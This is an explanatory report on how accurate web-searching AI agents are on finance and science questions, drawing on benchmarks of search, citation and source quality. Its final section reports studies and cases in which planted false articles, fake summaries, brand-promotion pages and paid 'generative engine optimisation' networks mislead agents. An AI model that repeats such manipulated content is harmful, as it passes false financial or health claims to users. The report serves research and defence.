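# How reliable AI agents are when they answer finance and science questions from web search

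## How an AI agent answers a question from the web

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools, such as a search engine, over several steps before it answers. Agents that search the web range from ordinary chatbots, which may run a query or two before replying, to the "deep research" products of OpenAI and Google, which read many pages and write a cited report. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that the share of replies involving a web search had risen over time on all four.

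Finance and science questions are hard for these systems because a wrong answer can look plausible, and a reader cannot tell it from the right one without opening the sources. A finance question usually has one right value for a given company, period and accounting measure, but the figure for a neighbouring quarter has the same format and looks just as credible. A science question more often needs a conclusion with its conditions: which patients it applies to, what the comparison was, which outcome was measured and how certain the finding is. An answer that omits a condition reads more smoothly than one that includes it.

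The question of how much revenue the chip maker NVIDIA made in the third quarter of its fiscal year 2026 has a definite answer, $57,006 million, which is in a table in the company's results release for that quarter. There is no such table for the question of whether semaglutide, a drug for type 2 diabetes and obesity, works as a treatment for diabetes.

In a web-only test, an agent can search the open web but has no specialised database. Domain-specific data access means the agent has tools to query a specialised collection, such as company filings, a financial database or a literature index. Many of these collections hold structured data, meaning values in labelled fields (company, measure, period, unit), so a query for one quarter's revenue returns a number instead of a page. Developers often connect agents to these collections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard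 for linking agents to outside tools and databases. What follows describes the web-only case.

### From query to cited answer

An agent first decides whether to search. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model may or may not search, depending on the prompt. Models differ widely in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. In the donated conversations, travel prompts led to a search more often than health prompts. If an agent answers a question about semaglutide without searching, the reader has no page to check.

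If it does search, the agent has to turn the question into queries, which involves splitting it into parts. *OpenSaC* (2026), a paper on a programming library for research agents, gives the example of comparing labour markets across states. The agent must find data series for unemployment, employment and earnings, check how each is defined, and match the places and months. For the NVIDIA question, it must also check the fiscal calendar. For the semaglutide question, it must split the search by outcome, since blood sugar, body weight and heart disease are separate matters. In the donated conversations, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok, and later queries tended to add dates, places and names.

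Agents often fail because they write poor search queries. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, gave agents only a search tool and a page-fetching tool, then ran them on about 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. GPT-5 served as an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' work, usually by comparing answers with a reference) and classified the failures. On BrowseComp, whose questions need long browsing, ineffective queries were the most frequent fault, found in 47 of 100 runs with MiroThinker-30B and 41 with GPT-5-mini. Both models are small, so the kinds of failure probably apply to stronger agents better than the counts do.

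The search tool answers each query with a ranked list of pages, giving each page's title, address and snippet, the short extract that search engines show under a link. A query returned about 14 pages on average on ChatGPT and between five and six on DeepSeek. For the NVIDIA question, the titles in this list can be misleading. NVIDIA's fiscal years run ahead of the calendar, and its third quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 25 October 2026. When the company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for that quarter, the technology site TechPowerUp reprinted the release under the headline *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. The headline uses the calendar year and the word "earnings" for revenue (net income was $65.3 billion). TweakTown's article on the quarter that the question is about is titled *NVIDIA Q3 2025 results*, though its text gives the correct fiscal year.

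An agent that reads only titles and snippets can return $115.8 billion, about twice the true figure, and cite a page where that number appears next to "Q3 2026". Yu and colleagues call relying on snippets without opening the page "surface-level skimming", and counted it in 17 BrowseComp runs with MiroThinker and 20 with GPT-5-mini. Some search tools return only snippets, which lowers accuracy.

Opening a page helps an agent only if the page is a good source. Source quality means how authoritative, accurate, current and suitable for the question a cited page is. The safest choice is usually the primary source, the document in which someone first officially stated the fact, such as a company filing, an official statistic or a study's own paper. OpenAI's documentation shows how a developer can steer an agent toward such sources. Its example, a question about semaglutide in diabetes, limits the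 search to PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov and three health agencies and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Few people who type a question into a chatbot will have set such a filter. The agent may also be unable to open the better page. MiroThinker ran into anti-scraping barriers, which websites use to block automated readers, on 392 of its 4,666 steps on BrowseComp, or about one in twelve.

Next the agent extracts the facts. NVIDIA's fiscal 2026 release lists three revenue figures side by side, in millions of dollars: $57,006 for the quarter in question, $46,743 for the previous quarter and $35,082 for the same quarter a year earlier. The fiscal 2027 release gives the first figure as $57.0 billion, in the last of three columns. If the agent reads the wrong column, it reports a real NVIDIA revenue figure for the wrong quarter. For semaglutide, the agent has to extract the patient group, dose,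 comparison and length of follow-up along with the result.

Errors of this type are frequent even on simpler material. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI tested six models with web search on questions about each day's BBC news over two weeks in February 2026. Failure to retrieve a useful page caused 38.8% of the errors, according to the summary in *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*. Another 32.7% occurred when the model found a page on the right topic but its details did not fit the question, which is also how the $115.8 billion error arises.

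Where pages disagree, the agent has to reconcile them. For NVIDIA this is easy in principle, because the dates on which the quarters ended show that "Q3 2025" and "Q3 FY26" are the same quarter. Two semaglutide trials with different results may both be right, because they enrolled different patients or measured different things, and picking one would misstate the evidence. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 long reports from each of two research agents and found neglect of contradictions, or overreliance on one source, in 10 reports from one agent and 23 from the other. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) annotated a research agent's failed runs by hand and likewise found wrong inferences from information the agent already had.

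Many questions then need a calculation, and any earlier error carries through to the result. NVIDIA's revenue growth over the year is 57,006 divided by 35,082, minus one, or 62%. With the mislabelled $115.8 billion in the numerator, the result is 230%, even though the arithmetic is correct. In medicine, the usual problem is the choice of measure. If a complication struck 10 of 100 patients on a placebo and 8 of 100 on a drug, the risk fell by 20% in relative terms and by 2 percentage points in absolute terms, and an answer that gives only the 20% is misleading.

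The agent may stop searching too early. In 75 of 100 runs on XBench-DS, another of the four benchmarks, GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence, compared with one run for MiroThinker. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 41%, compared with 73% for MiroThinker.

Last, the agent writes the answer and attaches citations. The OpenAI tool distinguishes the pages the model consulted from the usually smaller number it cites, so the visible links usually show only some of the pages behind the text. Citation support is whether the cited page states what the answer attributes to it. Traceability is whether the reader can follow each figure or claim back to an exact place in a source. For example, a figure is easier to trace from a link to NVIDIA's release, with the table and column named, than from a link to the company's newsroom. The agent may also fill gaps with text that has no source. Yu and colleagues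 found claims without support in the retrieved pages in 25 of the 100 reports from one research agent and 80 of those from the other. To grade long answers, researchers often break them into atomic criteria, small requirements that a grader can check one at a time, such as "gives revenue of $57.0 billion" or "states that the trial compared the drug with a placebo".

### Memory and retrieved pages

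Some of that unsupported text comes from the model's parameters, which hold a great deal of information from its training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. Every answer mixes it with the pages the agent has just retrieved, and the text doesn't show which information came from which source. A recent model may well have learned NVIDIA's quarterly revenue of $57.0 billion, published in November 2025, during training, but a model trained before 17 November 2026 cannot have learned the $115.8 billion figure published that day.

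To separate claims that agents took from the web from those they remembered, Amani and colleagues checked each claim in an answer against the pages that the agent had cited or had retrieved without citing. At least 15 to 20% of claims had no support in either and presumably came from memory. These claims scored lowest for factual accuracy. On ChatGPT they averaged 2.84 on a scale up to 5, against 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation right beside them. The researchers also reran prompts for which models had chosen to search, this time with search switched off. Factuality was higher with search for GPT-5.3-chat (3.50 against 2.81), Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash, but slightly lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.29 against 3.41). LLM judges gave all these scores and were within one point of human graders only 67 to 77% of the time, so the small difference for Claude is weak evidence.

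Memory also makes search ability harder to test. If a model can answer a benchmark question without searching, a right answer is little evidence of how well it searches. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) documents that agents also sometimes come across leaked benchmark answers online.

### LiveBrowseComp

The most direct test of this problem is *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), by Fan and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. They began with three experiments on existing benchmarks.

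In the first test, six models answered questions from four benchmarks without any tools. Each model had four attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. This scoring is generous, and the prompt told the models to guess when unsure. The scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions from memory.

Fan and colleagues then gave the tools back but removed from the search index every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. All six models did worse than with no search. Their average accuracy fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm a guess and lose direction when they find no confirmation. The drop could also reflect appropriate caution. The default search prompt told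 models to avoid unsupported speculation, whereas the memory-only prompt asked for a best guess, and an analyst would want an agent to drop a guess it can't support. The experiment scored only right answers, so it does not show how often agents admitted failure rather than giving another wrong answer.

The third experiment traced where the queries came from. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, four models used it within the next three rounds only 24.7 to 32.2% of the time. In the chatbot logs of Amani and colleagues, by contrast, most query terms came from the user's words or earlier results, and few came from memory. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. BrowseComp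 questions are puzzles made of obscure clues, which encourage guessing at the answer, while ordinary users tend to name the thing they are asking about.

For their own benchmark, the researchers wanted questions that models could not answer from memory. They drew events from six continuously updated databases covering world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They kept only events from the previous 90 days, excluding famous ones and any whose details might still change. Human annotators turned these into 335 questions, each with one short answer and at least one clue that depended on the recent event. Other annotators checked the evidence, and the team removed any question that any of three testers could solve within 30 minutes. Every model scored below 2% without tools.

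Eleven models then answered the questions using search, a page reader and a code tool, all inside the same agent software, which the group had developed earlier. The scores are the average percentage of correct answers over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
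| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |

The average drop is about 29 points. Harder questions do not seem to be the cause, because a separate group of people, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. Most of the agents still matched or beat these people on recent events, but they lost the large lead they had on BrowseComp.

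Fan and colleagues also argue that rankings on older benchmarks no longer predict live performance, but their evidence is weaker than this claim. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. The four proprietary models took the top four places on recent events. The clearest reversal was DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions.

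All the runs used one search service, and some of the drop may reflect how well it covers obscure new pages. None of the six databases holds company results or clinical trials, so applying the result to finance and science is an inference. That inference is strongest for a quarter reported last week or a trial published last month, because the agent can rely only on search. None of the eleven models is newer than May 2026, and scores on the older benchmark, BrowseComp, have since risen. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists Kimi K3, released in July, at 91.2%. It is unclear from a fixed set of questions how much of that rise came from better searching and how much from memory.

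## Which sources agents find and cite

A page appears as a source in an answer only if the search provider ranks it, the agent picks it by its title and snippet, and the agent then cites it. Agents cite only a fraction of the pages they retrieve. A company filing or trial report can drop out at any of these steps, and the reader sees only the cited pages.

### How much agents cite

Amani and colleagues used donated conversations to measure the citation rate, which they defined as the share of pages in the search results that the agent cites.

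| Platform | Pages in search results, per reply | Pages cited, per reply | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

The share of search results that a model cites depends partly on how many pages the search returns, the software around the model and what people ask. When the researchers ran their 1,000 test prompts through the models' developer interfaces, Grok-4.3 cited 25.5% of its results, far more than Grok did in the app. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 39.7% and GPT-5.3-chat 10.6%. Within ChatGPT, newer models tended to cite a smaller share, from 17.5% for GPT-4o to 14.7% for GPT-5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.2.

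Agents should discard irrelevant pages, so a low citation rate is not a fault in itself, but some uncited pages still shape the answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by a page the agent had retrieved but not cited, and by none of the pages it cited.

Amani and colleagues also compared the sites that agents cited with all the sites in their search results, using Tranco, which ranks whole websites by popularity. Cited pages came from higher-ranked sites than the results as a whole. This is better read as a preference for well-known sites, though the researchers describe it as a preference for more authoritative sources. Reddit and YouTube led the search results on ChatGPT and Grok, while programming sites such as GitHub led on Claude. The Chinese social network Xiaohongshu ranked high on DeepSeek. Ten sites supplied 21.3% of all results on ChatGPT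 and 32.3% on Grok. The platforms still differed when every model received the same prompts, so the differences come largely from the search systems and not from the users.

### What the agent sees before it opens a page

Developers often treat search providers as interchangeable. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether they are by giving a GPT-5.4 agent the same 100 questions with three providers in turn (Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl). The questions came from SealQA-Hard, a benchmark where searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results. The prompt, step limit and tool for reading full pages stayed the same.

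The agent answered 25 questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl, but the search results gave it different evidence. A second model, Kimi K2.6, judged whether each search result was enough to establish the right answer without opening any page. It judged Brave's results sufficient on 30 questions, compared with 16 each for Tavily and Firecrawl. Brave also returned more snippet text, with a median of 7,810 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with 2,704 for Firecrawl. The agent opened pages more often when the results gave it less to read, on 81 questions with Firecrawl and 65 with Brave.

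The agent seldom opened the most useful pages. With each provider, it opened a page whose snippet already contained the answer on only three questions. Skipping the page is reasonable if the snippet answers the question, but the agent often used snippets badly. With each provider, it gave more than 50 wrong answers even though the text of the right answer appeared somewhere in what it had retrieved. This count is crude because a short answer, such as a number, can appear by chance. One question was about the singer Blake Shelton's wins between 2015 and 2023. One snippet listed the five winning seasons, several others repeated his lifetime total of nine, and the agent answered nine without opening a page. An agent that answers a question about quarterly revenue with the full-year figure makes the same mistake.

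The agent also got different questions right with different providers. It was right with all three on only 10 questions and with at least one on 44, so choosing the best provider for each question would have added 18 points to the best single-provider score. Selvam and Ghosh ran each provider once, so some of those 18 points may come from variation between runs. The sample is also small, and the uncertainty range for the difference between Brave and Tavily extends from nine questions in favour of one to nine in favour of the other.

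An earlier test did find a gap in accuracy between search providers. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025), an agent called OpenHands-Versa was tested on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants. It solved 56.96% of the questions with Brave, 58.18% with Exa and 64.24% with Tavily. The researchers name as one of the main reasons for Tavily's lead that it supplied an answer written by a language model from all the results. Selvam and Ghosh switched that feature off, so the two results are compatible. A ready-made answer can help an agent even if the underlying ranking is no better. But because another model writes that answer, the agent may pass on a figure that it has never seen on the source page.

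### SourceBench

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded the cited pages themselves, which neither of these comparisons did. It used eight measures, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Three cover the content's relevance to the question, factual accuracy and objectivity. The other five cover the page's freshness, the accountability of its owner, the accountability of its author, the authority of its domain and the clarity of its layout. The content measures carry one and a half times the weight of the others in an overall score out of 100.

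The researchers drew 100 queries, 20 from each of five existing datasets, covering shopping, multi-step lookups, fact-checking, debatable questions and questions from the forum Quora. They ran the queries through eight language models with search, three search tools built for AI, and Google, taking only Google's top five results. This produced 3,996 sources, and an LLM judge graded the full text of each page.

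| System | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Domain authority | Overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee (search tool) | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.24 | 4.21 | 4.18 | 81.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.08 | 81.3 |
| Exa (search tool) | 3.65 | 4.12 | 4.24 | 80.1 |
| Google | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
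| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.63 | 4.13 | 3.99 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.63 | 4.10 | 3.96 | 79.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.69 | 4.08 | 4.18 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.52 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 78.3 |
| Tavily (search tool) | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 came first on six of the eight measures, and its lead comes from accuracy, objectivity and accountability. On relevance it scored slightly below Google's top five results. Gensee found the most relevant pages, but their authority was middling. The other eleven systems fall within about five points of one another, and their order is uncertain because the judge is imprecise. Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand to check the judge. Jin and colleagues report that its average error was within 0.5 points on every measure, but their own figures show larger errors on three, up to 0.91 for freshness.

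Source quality was only loosely related to accuracy. On the multi-step lookup questions, where an answer had to match the reference exactly, GPT-5 had the best sources and the highest accuracy, at 18%. GPT-4o ranked fourth of nine systems for source quality but last for accuracy, at 5%.

Jin and colleagues then tested the effects of the model and the search tool separately. They paired the chat and reasoning versions of DeepSeek-3.2 with Gensee and Tavily, the search tools that had scored highest and lowest. The chat model with Gensee scored 75.99 for source quality, and the reasoning model with Tavily scored 75.82. They conclude from this that good search can substitute for reasoning and even outperform it.

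A lead of 0.17 points is a tie, and even its direction is doubtful, because applying the weights from the main results to the eight measures published for each pairing gives 85.4 for the chat model with Gensee and 85.6 for the reasoning model with Tavily. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that the chat model's sources improved by about six points when Gensee replaced Tavily, while the reasoning model's got slightly worse. Reasoning seems to have made up for weak search. In one shopping query that the researchers traced, the reasoning model searched again because Tavily's results had missed some of the requirements. The researchers graded the pages, not the correctness of the answers, and one of them, Yiying Zhang, is also affiliated with GenseeAI, which makes Gensee.

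### Rating sites for credibility

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, rated sites instead of individual pages. They took 100 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues in various countries. They put each claim to four chat assistants in six wordings, three from a user checking the claim and three from a user who believed it.

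The researchers relied mainly on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades about 8,000 domains on factual reporting. Sites rated "mostly factual" or better counted as credible, while satire sites and those rated "low" or worse counted as non-credible. The researchers also added their own categories, treating government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed.

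Perplexity had the highest share of credible sources, at 86.3%, followed by Qwen Chat at 80.0%, GPT-4o at 75.2% and GPT-5 at 71.4%. Non-credible sites made up between 0.7% and 2.3% of sources overall. They were most common on the war in Ukraine, where they reached 4.6% for GPT-4o. Perplexity cited about six sources per conversation and GPT-5 about 20, which may partly explain GPT-5's lower share. In the 58 of 600 conversations where GPT-5 automatically switched to its slower "thinking" mode, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The questions in those 58 conversations may also have differed from the others, since GPT-5 wasn't assigned to thinking mode at random.

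Credible and non-credible sites together account for only 73% of GPT-5's sources. The rest are mixed or possibly unrated. According to the paper's main text, unrated sites are excluded from the calculation, but the formula in the appendix gives them the same neutral score as mixed sites. If the study excluded them, its figures cover only rated sites. If it counted them, citing an unrated site lowered an assistant's credibility rate as much as citing a propaganda site. Three of the four assistants had their lowest credibility rates on local claims, possibly because their sources were poor or because few local outlets have a rating.

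### The relevant page with the wrong details

A page can come from a reputable site, address the right topic and still give the wrong answer. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* cites figures on this problem from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, in which Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 wrong answers to their news questions into eight types. The two most common were failed retrieval (38.8%) and relevant pages with the wrong details (32.7%). Only 49 errors (3.3%) came from misreading the correct page.

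The researchers call an answer "smart wrong" when the model faithfully reports the wrong details from a relevant page. Some of these answers used the wrong scope, such as crude oil imports instead of all imports, or male cricket players instead of all players. In another case, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but the model answered from English-language pages that gave 10 to 12%. A finance agent makes a scope error if it reports a company's data-centre revenue as its total revenue, and a science agent makes one if it applies a result in adults with obesity to all adults.

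The split between error types is approximate. Three language models classified each error by majority vote. All three agreed on 54.5% of the errors, and a fixed order of priority decided the type for the 9.4% on which all three differed. The BBC article behind each question also served as the answer key, so a model could lose a point for giving a defensible figure from elsewhere. One BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, while the usual figure is 4,096 km, or about 2,545 miles.

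Access rules also affect which pages agents cite. The BBC restricts automated readers, and Suzgun and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it, GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of replies, and Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, because other outlets had usually reported the same fact. A footnote in a small company's accounts or a secondary outcome in a clinical trial may be reported in only one place.

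### Popularity and ratings as signs of authority

No study has properly tested popularity or site ratings on finance and science questions. SourceBench has no category for either field. The credibility study comes closest, with 20 health claims on which 77 to 92% of sources were credible. How these measures work still shows where they would mislead.

Both apply to a whole site, while a finance or science question depends on one document. The US Securities and Exchange Commission publishes the filings of thousands of companies on one site. A rating for that site helps separate a filing from a blog post, but every filing there gets the same rating, including one for the wrong year or one that the company has since corrected. PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, was the second most cited site for GPT-5 in the study by Vykopal and colleagues. It lists large randomised trials alongside small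 studies with no comparison group, and they all get the same site rating. A site with a good record can also contain a false page.

A primary source can be less popular than other pages on the same subject. For example, a finance portal that copies figures from a small company's investor page draws many more visitors than the page itself. If agents lean toward well-known sites, they will tend to cite the copy, which may carry errors such as the mislabelled quarter in the headline about NVIDIA's revenue. One documented case is the merchant seafarers question, where better-known English pages displaced the article with the right figure.

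A page-level measure such as SourceBench's comes closer to what these questions need, but it would probably undervalue some primary sources. A company filing would often lose points for author accountability because it has no named author with a biography, and for layout because its tables are dense. Jin and colleagues also found that freshness had almost no correlation with any other measure, so a reputable page was hardly more likely to be up to date. Their judge was least accurate on freshness, though, which would make any real correlation look weaker. If the finding holds, it matters most in finance, where last quarter's release on the company's own site is authoritative but out of date.

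Agents could compensate by judging the credibility of sources themselves. *RAGCap-Bench* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models to pick out the less credible sources from a list. Models chose exactly the right set only 10 to 40% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 35% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 84% with partial credit, so it identified most of the weak sources but usually not all of them. The test is harder than ordinary searching because the researchers removed questions on which every model chose the same option. Its questions cover many subjects, whereas some finance benchmarks now score source verification directly and a biology benchmark includes a source-quality task.

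## What happens when search results are false, manipulated or out of date

An agent that cites a weak page may still answer correctly, because the page may be right. A false page that looks as trustworthy as the other results is a harder test. Some of these pages were written to mislead, and others were correct when published but are now out of date. Their effect is difficult to measure on the live web because nobody has labelled the false pages, rankings change daily, and the model may have learned the answer in training.

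### One false article in an invented web

Shah and Ozgur (2026) avoided these problems in *Synthetic Web* by building an artificial web. GPT-5 generated four fictional worlds with their own laws, organisations and events, and wrote 15,476 articles across 77 websites. Shah and Ozgur gave 43% of the sites low credibility, and each world has a record of its true facts. To rule out answers from memory, they asked GPT-5 each question four times without search and dropped any it answered correctly at least twice, which left 587 questions.

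The agents could run searches that returned ten results at a time and open articles, for up to 100 rounds. Their instructions warned that articles might contain errors or fabrications and asked them to compare sources. Six OpenAI models answered every question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with altered ones. The only difference was that one plausible false article came first in the results of the opening search, and the agents could still find every truthful article.

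One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law for running an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. Four independent articles gave the figure as $2.5 million. A false article gave it as $8.7 million, cited a study that did not exist and called the correct figure a common mistake. In a typical failed run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

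| Model | Accuracy with ordinary results (%) | Accuracy with one false article (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| o4-mini | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| o1-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two smallest models got almost nothing right in either condition, so only the other four show the effect of the false article. These four did not search more when they met conflicting information. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. Some runs stopped after one or two calls. In others, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure. The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell, so a reader could not have used it to spot the misled answers.

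People did far better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the worlds, they answered 98% correctly with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. The sample is small, and each question appeared in both conditions, so an earlier attempt may have helped with the later one. Shah and Ozgur use the result only to show that the questions were answerable, and it is good evidence of that.

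The two conditions differed by only one article, so that article must have caused the drop. A study of the live web could not establish the cause with such certainty. But an invented web cannot show how often a false page ranks first in real search results. Its sites also have no reputations, so an agent cannot know which are reliable, whereas it has probably learned a good deal about a real source such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The agents may therefore be misled more often in this test than they would be on questions about a large company or a well-studied drug. The test is closer to real conditions for a small company or a new treatment, which few sites cover and the model knows little about.

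Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust the top result because of its position. They never placed the article lower in the results, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of its position from the effect of its presence.

### Tests on newer models

All six of those models date from 2024 and 2025. The closest test of newer models is *DRNoise* (2026). Researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University and two other universities wrote its 100 tasks, which resemble due diligence. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all its March shipments on time. The answer comes from combining certificates, schedules and arrival records, and two separate chains of records lead to it. In the second condition, the researchers added one ordinary-looking summary that named the wrong supplier.

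| Model | Correct without the false summary (%) | Correct with it (%) | Right answers that changed to the false one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

With the false summary, GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record in all 100 runs, but it stopped searching sooner. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it found a complete chain of records in 16 runs instead of 45. When it was given all the records at once and didn't have to search, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly despite the false summary. The model could work out the answer from the records, but when it had to search for them, it settled for the summary's answer.

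The design favours the false summary because no truthful document gives the answer directly. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a truthful report that stated the answer, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 63. A question about quarterly revenue is closer to the case with the truthful report, because the company's own release contains the figure, while a question that requires combining several filings is closer to the original design.

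False search results can also mislead agents that write long reports. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, had a model write false documents for 100 research tasks and added them to the search results of two open-source research agents, each running on three different models. Without these documents, no final report endorsed the false conclusion as its own. With one document, 54.7% did. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three.

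Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search had all identified as false, then used three of those models to power the research agents. The models could recognise the false documents when asked to check them, but often did not when the same documents turned up during research. Documents that arrived just before the agent wrote its report misled agents most often (85.5%), compared with 40.5% for documents present from the start. Documents in the style of a research paper misled agents more often (61.0%) than those in the style of a social media post (37.5%).

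The position of the false documents in the search results made little difference. The rate was 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last. This weakens the idea that agents are misled mainly by trusting the top result.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, also found no significant effect of rank, though the agents they tested resisted manipulation far better. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology and replaced some of the search results with pages promoting a particular brand. On average, the agents recommended that brand in 13.4% of cases. The rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

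The lower rates are probably due more to the task than to the models. An agent asked to recommend a product can compare an unfamiliar brand with ones it knows and with the genuine results beside it, but its memory doesn't help in an invented world or with invented shipping records. On Gemini 3 Flash, manipulation also succeeded more often when more sources that seemed independent agreed: 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source did not raise the rate.

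None of the models in these three experiments is newer than July 2026, so they may understate what current agents can resist.

Accurate pages can also mislead an agent, and fact-checking the pages would not catch the resulting error. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the agent had received. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3 points across 12 pairings of model and benchmark.

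### Paid content presented as advice

Companies now pay for generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing pages so that AI assistants retrieve and repeat them. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how easy this was by publishing a false article about hot-dog eating on his own website. ChatGPT and Google's AI results repeated it, but Claude did not, according to Futurism, a technology news site. A month later China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service that had led major assistants to recommend a made-up product within days.

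In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one such business by paying a vendor to promote a company that did not exist. They noted which accounts published the articles, then used the names of other clients promoted by those accounts to find more accounts. In total, they found 1,985 accounts that had published 466,357 promotional articles on three Chinese platforms. Among the smaller clients, health products accounted for 17% of the articles and financial services for 14%. The typical account on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, had nine followers, so the articles depended on search engines and assistants to find them.

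In October 2026 Tang and colleagues asked nine Chinese and American assistants the questions the articles were meant to answer, such as which brand of a product to buy. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Counting every page that mentions the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant Wenxin had the highest share of pages written by network accounts, at 18%, while ChatGPT cited none that the researchers could trace to a network account. One cited page, on the portal Sina Finance, promoted a quercetin supplement with a claimed "lung-clearing effect" 87% ahead of its rivals.

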